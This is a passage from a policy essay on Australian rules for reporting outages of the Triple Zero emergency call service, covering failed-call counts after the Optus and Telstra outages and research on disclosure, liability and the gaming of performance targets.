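ACMA had already made stricter rules in April 2025 as part of its *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019*. They took effect on 1 November, six weeks after the Optus outage. During an outage that affects emergency calls, the carrier must share the outage's scale, likely cause, area and expected end with Telstra, the emergency services in the affected state, ACMA and others. It must send updates at least every six hours on the first day and daily after that. According to ACMA's *Access to the emergency call service during network outages*, carriers have to share only what they know at the time.

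The carrier must also send a written report to ACMA and the communications department within 45 days of fixing a major outage. The report must include a plan to prevent similar outages and the number of failed emergency calls "that the carrier has been able to identify". That wording is realistic, but it lets a carrier with poor monitoring report a lower number. The report would be more useful if the carrier also had to explain how it searched for failed calls and which parts of the network it couldn't check.

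The rules divide outages by size:

| Class | Services affected | Duration | Report within 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | At least 100,000, or all of a provider's services in a state or territory | Over 60 minutes | Yes |
| Significant local, regional | At least 1,000 | Over 6 hours | No |
| Significant local, remote | At least 250 | Over 3 hours | No |

An outage that cuts off 90,000 services in a major city usually belongs to neither class, no matter how long it lasts. The Optus outage of 11 September 2026 lasted 76 minutes and stopped about 190,000 customers from connecting, so it appears to be a major outage. If the deadline hasn't changed, the report is due by 26 October.

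It was also unclear whether a fault that blocks only emergency calls counts as an outage. In January 2026, ACMA proposed a note to a related standard, explaining that a phone that can't call an emergency number counts as unable to use its service (draft *Telecommunications (Customer Communications for Outages) Industry Standard Variation 2026 (No. 1)*). The size of such an outage should depend on how many phones couldn't have reached Triple Zero, not on how many people tried. Only 605 calls or callers were recorded in the affected area in 2025, far below 100,000.

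### What the public can see

In December 2025 the communications minister told ACMA to make carriers publish registers of past outages, according to the Triple Zero Custodian, the government unit that oversees the emergency call system. The registers had to be online by 30 June 2026 and cover outages resolved since 31 March (ACMA's *Telcos required to publish outage registers from 30 June* (2026)). They contain 20 types of information, including each outage's location by state, town, postcode and suburb (iTnews' *New ACMA rules to make telcos more accountable for outages* (2026)).

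ACCAN's *Proposed public register of telecommunications outages* (2026), a submission by the national consumer group for phone and internet users, asked for fixed geographical units and less discretion for carriers. The final rules include the units, but carriers still fill in many fields only "to the extent" that they know the answer.

The main fields in ACMA's *Industry rules for outage registers* include the cause, the times, the area and the number of services affected, but not the number of failed emergency calls, so the government may receive that number while the public doesn't. An outage can also appear in several carriers' registers, so anyone who adds up the registers' entries may count it more than once.

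Between outages, even the government has had little information. Carriers must deliver emergency calls but don't have to report how often they do so, according to the Triple Zero Custodian's *Triple Zero Legislative and Regulatory Review* (2026). Telstra reports on the calls that reach it, which leaves out any that fail on the way. In April 2026 the Custodian asked ACMA to order the three mobile networks to supply data on emergency call delivery. The review is due to finish in March 2027 and could make such reports permanent.

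Disclosed counts also need a time, a unit and a status such as "provisional". By the evening of the Telstra outage on 8 July 2026, the company had identified 333 failed or dropped emergency calls (IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Leaves Triple‑Zero Callers Stranded As PM Labels Failure 'Deeply Concerning'*). By the next day, it had made 639 welfare checks on people whose calls had failed (IBTimes UK's *Telstra Outage Update*). A second fault was still blocking some calls overnight, so the higher figure may include new failures as well as a correction to the first count.

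Publishing a breakdown lets readers check the total. In the first report, 138 of the 333 people had replied to a text message and Telstra phoned "the remaining 189". But the results of those calls (110 people who needed no help, six who did and 79 whom Telstra couldn't reach) add up to 195. Since 138 and 195 make 333, the 189 is probably a mistake.

### Whether anyone reads disclosures

Most people ignore long documents, so few residents would read the full record of a pumping-station display. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

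A disclosure can work even if few people read it, as long as it makes the organisation worry about its reputation. Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler (2003) studied hospitals in Wisconsin, some of which had their performance published while others got a private report or none. The hospitals in the public report did more to improve quality, especially where they had scored badly. Those hospitals weren't chosen at random, however, and such efforts don't always make patients safer.

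Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) repeated a famous study of hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurants with better data and found that posting the grades had no effect on hospital admissions for food-borne illness. The original study, by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), had found a drop of about 20%. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in southern California before the grades began.

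There is therefore stronger evidence that disclosure changes what organisations do than that it prevents harm. This is a reason to write the control room's full record for the regulator and managers, who have a duty to read it. Anything an operator has to know should be on the screen.

### Whether admitting uncertainty invites lawsuits

Companies also worry that a written admission will help someone sue them. Hospitals have the same worry about admitting errors. David Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues (2007) predicted that telling patients about medical injuries would probably lead to more claims, since many injured patients never sue and some don't know that an error harmed them.

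Results at the University of Michigan's hospitals were more encouraging. After the hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation, new claims fell from 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits (Kachalia et al., 2010). Claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too, and the offers of money may have mattered more than the admissions. Still, the large increase that hospitals feared did not happen there.

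A company can be liable even if it discloses nothing. ACMA is suing Optus for allegedly failing to connect emergency calls, not for anything Optus admitted about its monitoring. The riskiest entry in a disclosure record is a known defect that the company has left alone, because a court may treat it as evidence of negligence. The company can reduce that risk by recording what it will do about the defect and by when, and then doing it. Disclosing an honest error range is much less risky, since every measurement has one.

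Optus' *Submission to Triple Zero Custodian* (2026) supports more transparency but warns that detailed reports could reveal commercial or security secrets. It suggests publishing combined data without naming carriers, at least at first. It is reasonable to keep the location of a critical firewall secret, but an attacker would learn very little from each carrier's share of failed calls. Combining the data could also hide a regional failure, as the national total did in 2025.

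Optus also argues that a report after an outage adds little when a natural disaster caused it. That may be true of the plan to prevent another outage, but the number of people who couldn't reach Triple Zero matters whatever the cause.

### Whether companies game published measures

When a number affects people's reputations, they may improve the number instead of the service it measures. England set its ambulance services a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) report that some services altered their recorded times to bring them under eight minutes.

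Gaming isn't inevitable, though. Steven Kelman and John Friedman (2009) studied another English target, which limited waits in hospital emergency departments to four hours. Waits fell sharply, and the researchers found no sign of the harmful side effects they looked for. A target can therefore lead to real improvement, but the ambulance case shows that someone has to check the records.

The pumping company could lower its miss rate by testing only obvious faults, or by deciding after a miss that the fault wasn't serious. It could make this harder in three ways:

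1. Let an outsider choose the test faults and keep them secret until the test is over.
2. Fix the definition of a serious fault before the test. If the definition changes later, publish the results under both.
3. Publish misses, false alarms and time to detection together, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another.

### Who could check the record

The regulator is the obvious choice, if it can demand the underlying data. Australia's regulator, ACMA, has been able to order carriers to provide information about emergency calls since 31 October 2025, with penalties of up to A$30 million for each breach. It sent Optus the first such order two weeks later. The Custodian can require ACMA to issue these orders, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025).

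Such powers are only useful if the regulator uses them quickly and publishes what it finds. Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* reports that the Senate inquiry into the outages criticised ACMA for slow reporting, weak information-gathering powers and poor transparency. The criticism of its powers is hard to judge while the new ones have been used so little, but stronger powers would not fix slow reporting or poor transparency.

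Telstra can't verify the number of failed calls because it sees only the calls that reach it. It learned of the 2025 outage from a televised Optus press conference, iTnews reported. An independent tester can detect failed calls by placing test calls and checking whether they arrive. The University of Technology Sydney is working with the government and the mobile networks to build a centre that can do this.

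For the pumping stations, an engineer appointed by the regulator could inject faults and compare the results with the published miss rate, then check repair invoices and customer complaints for faults that the display did not show. The engineer should get the complaints directly from the call centre, because the team that runs the display may never have seen them.
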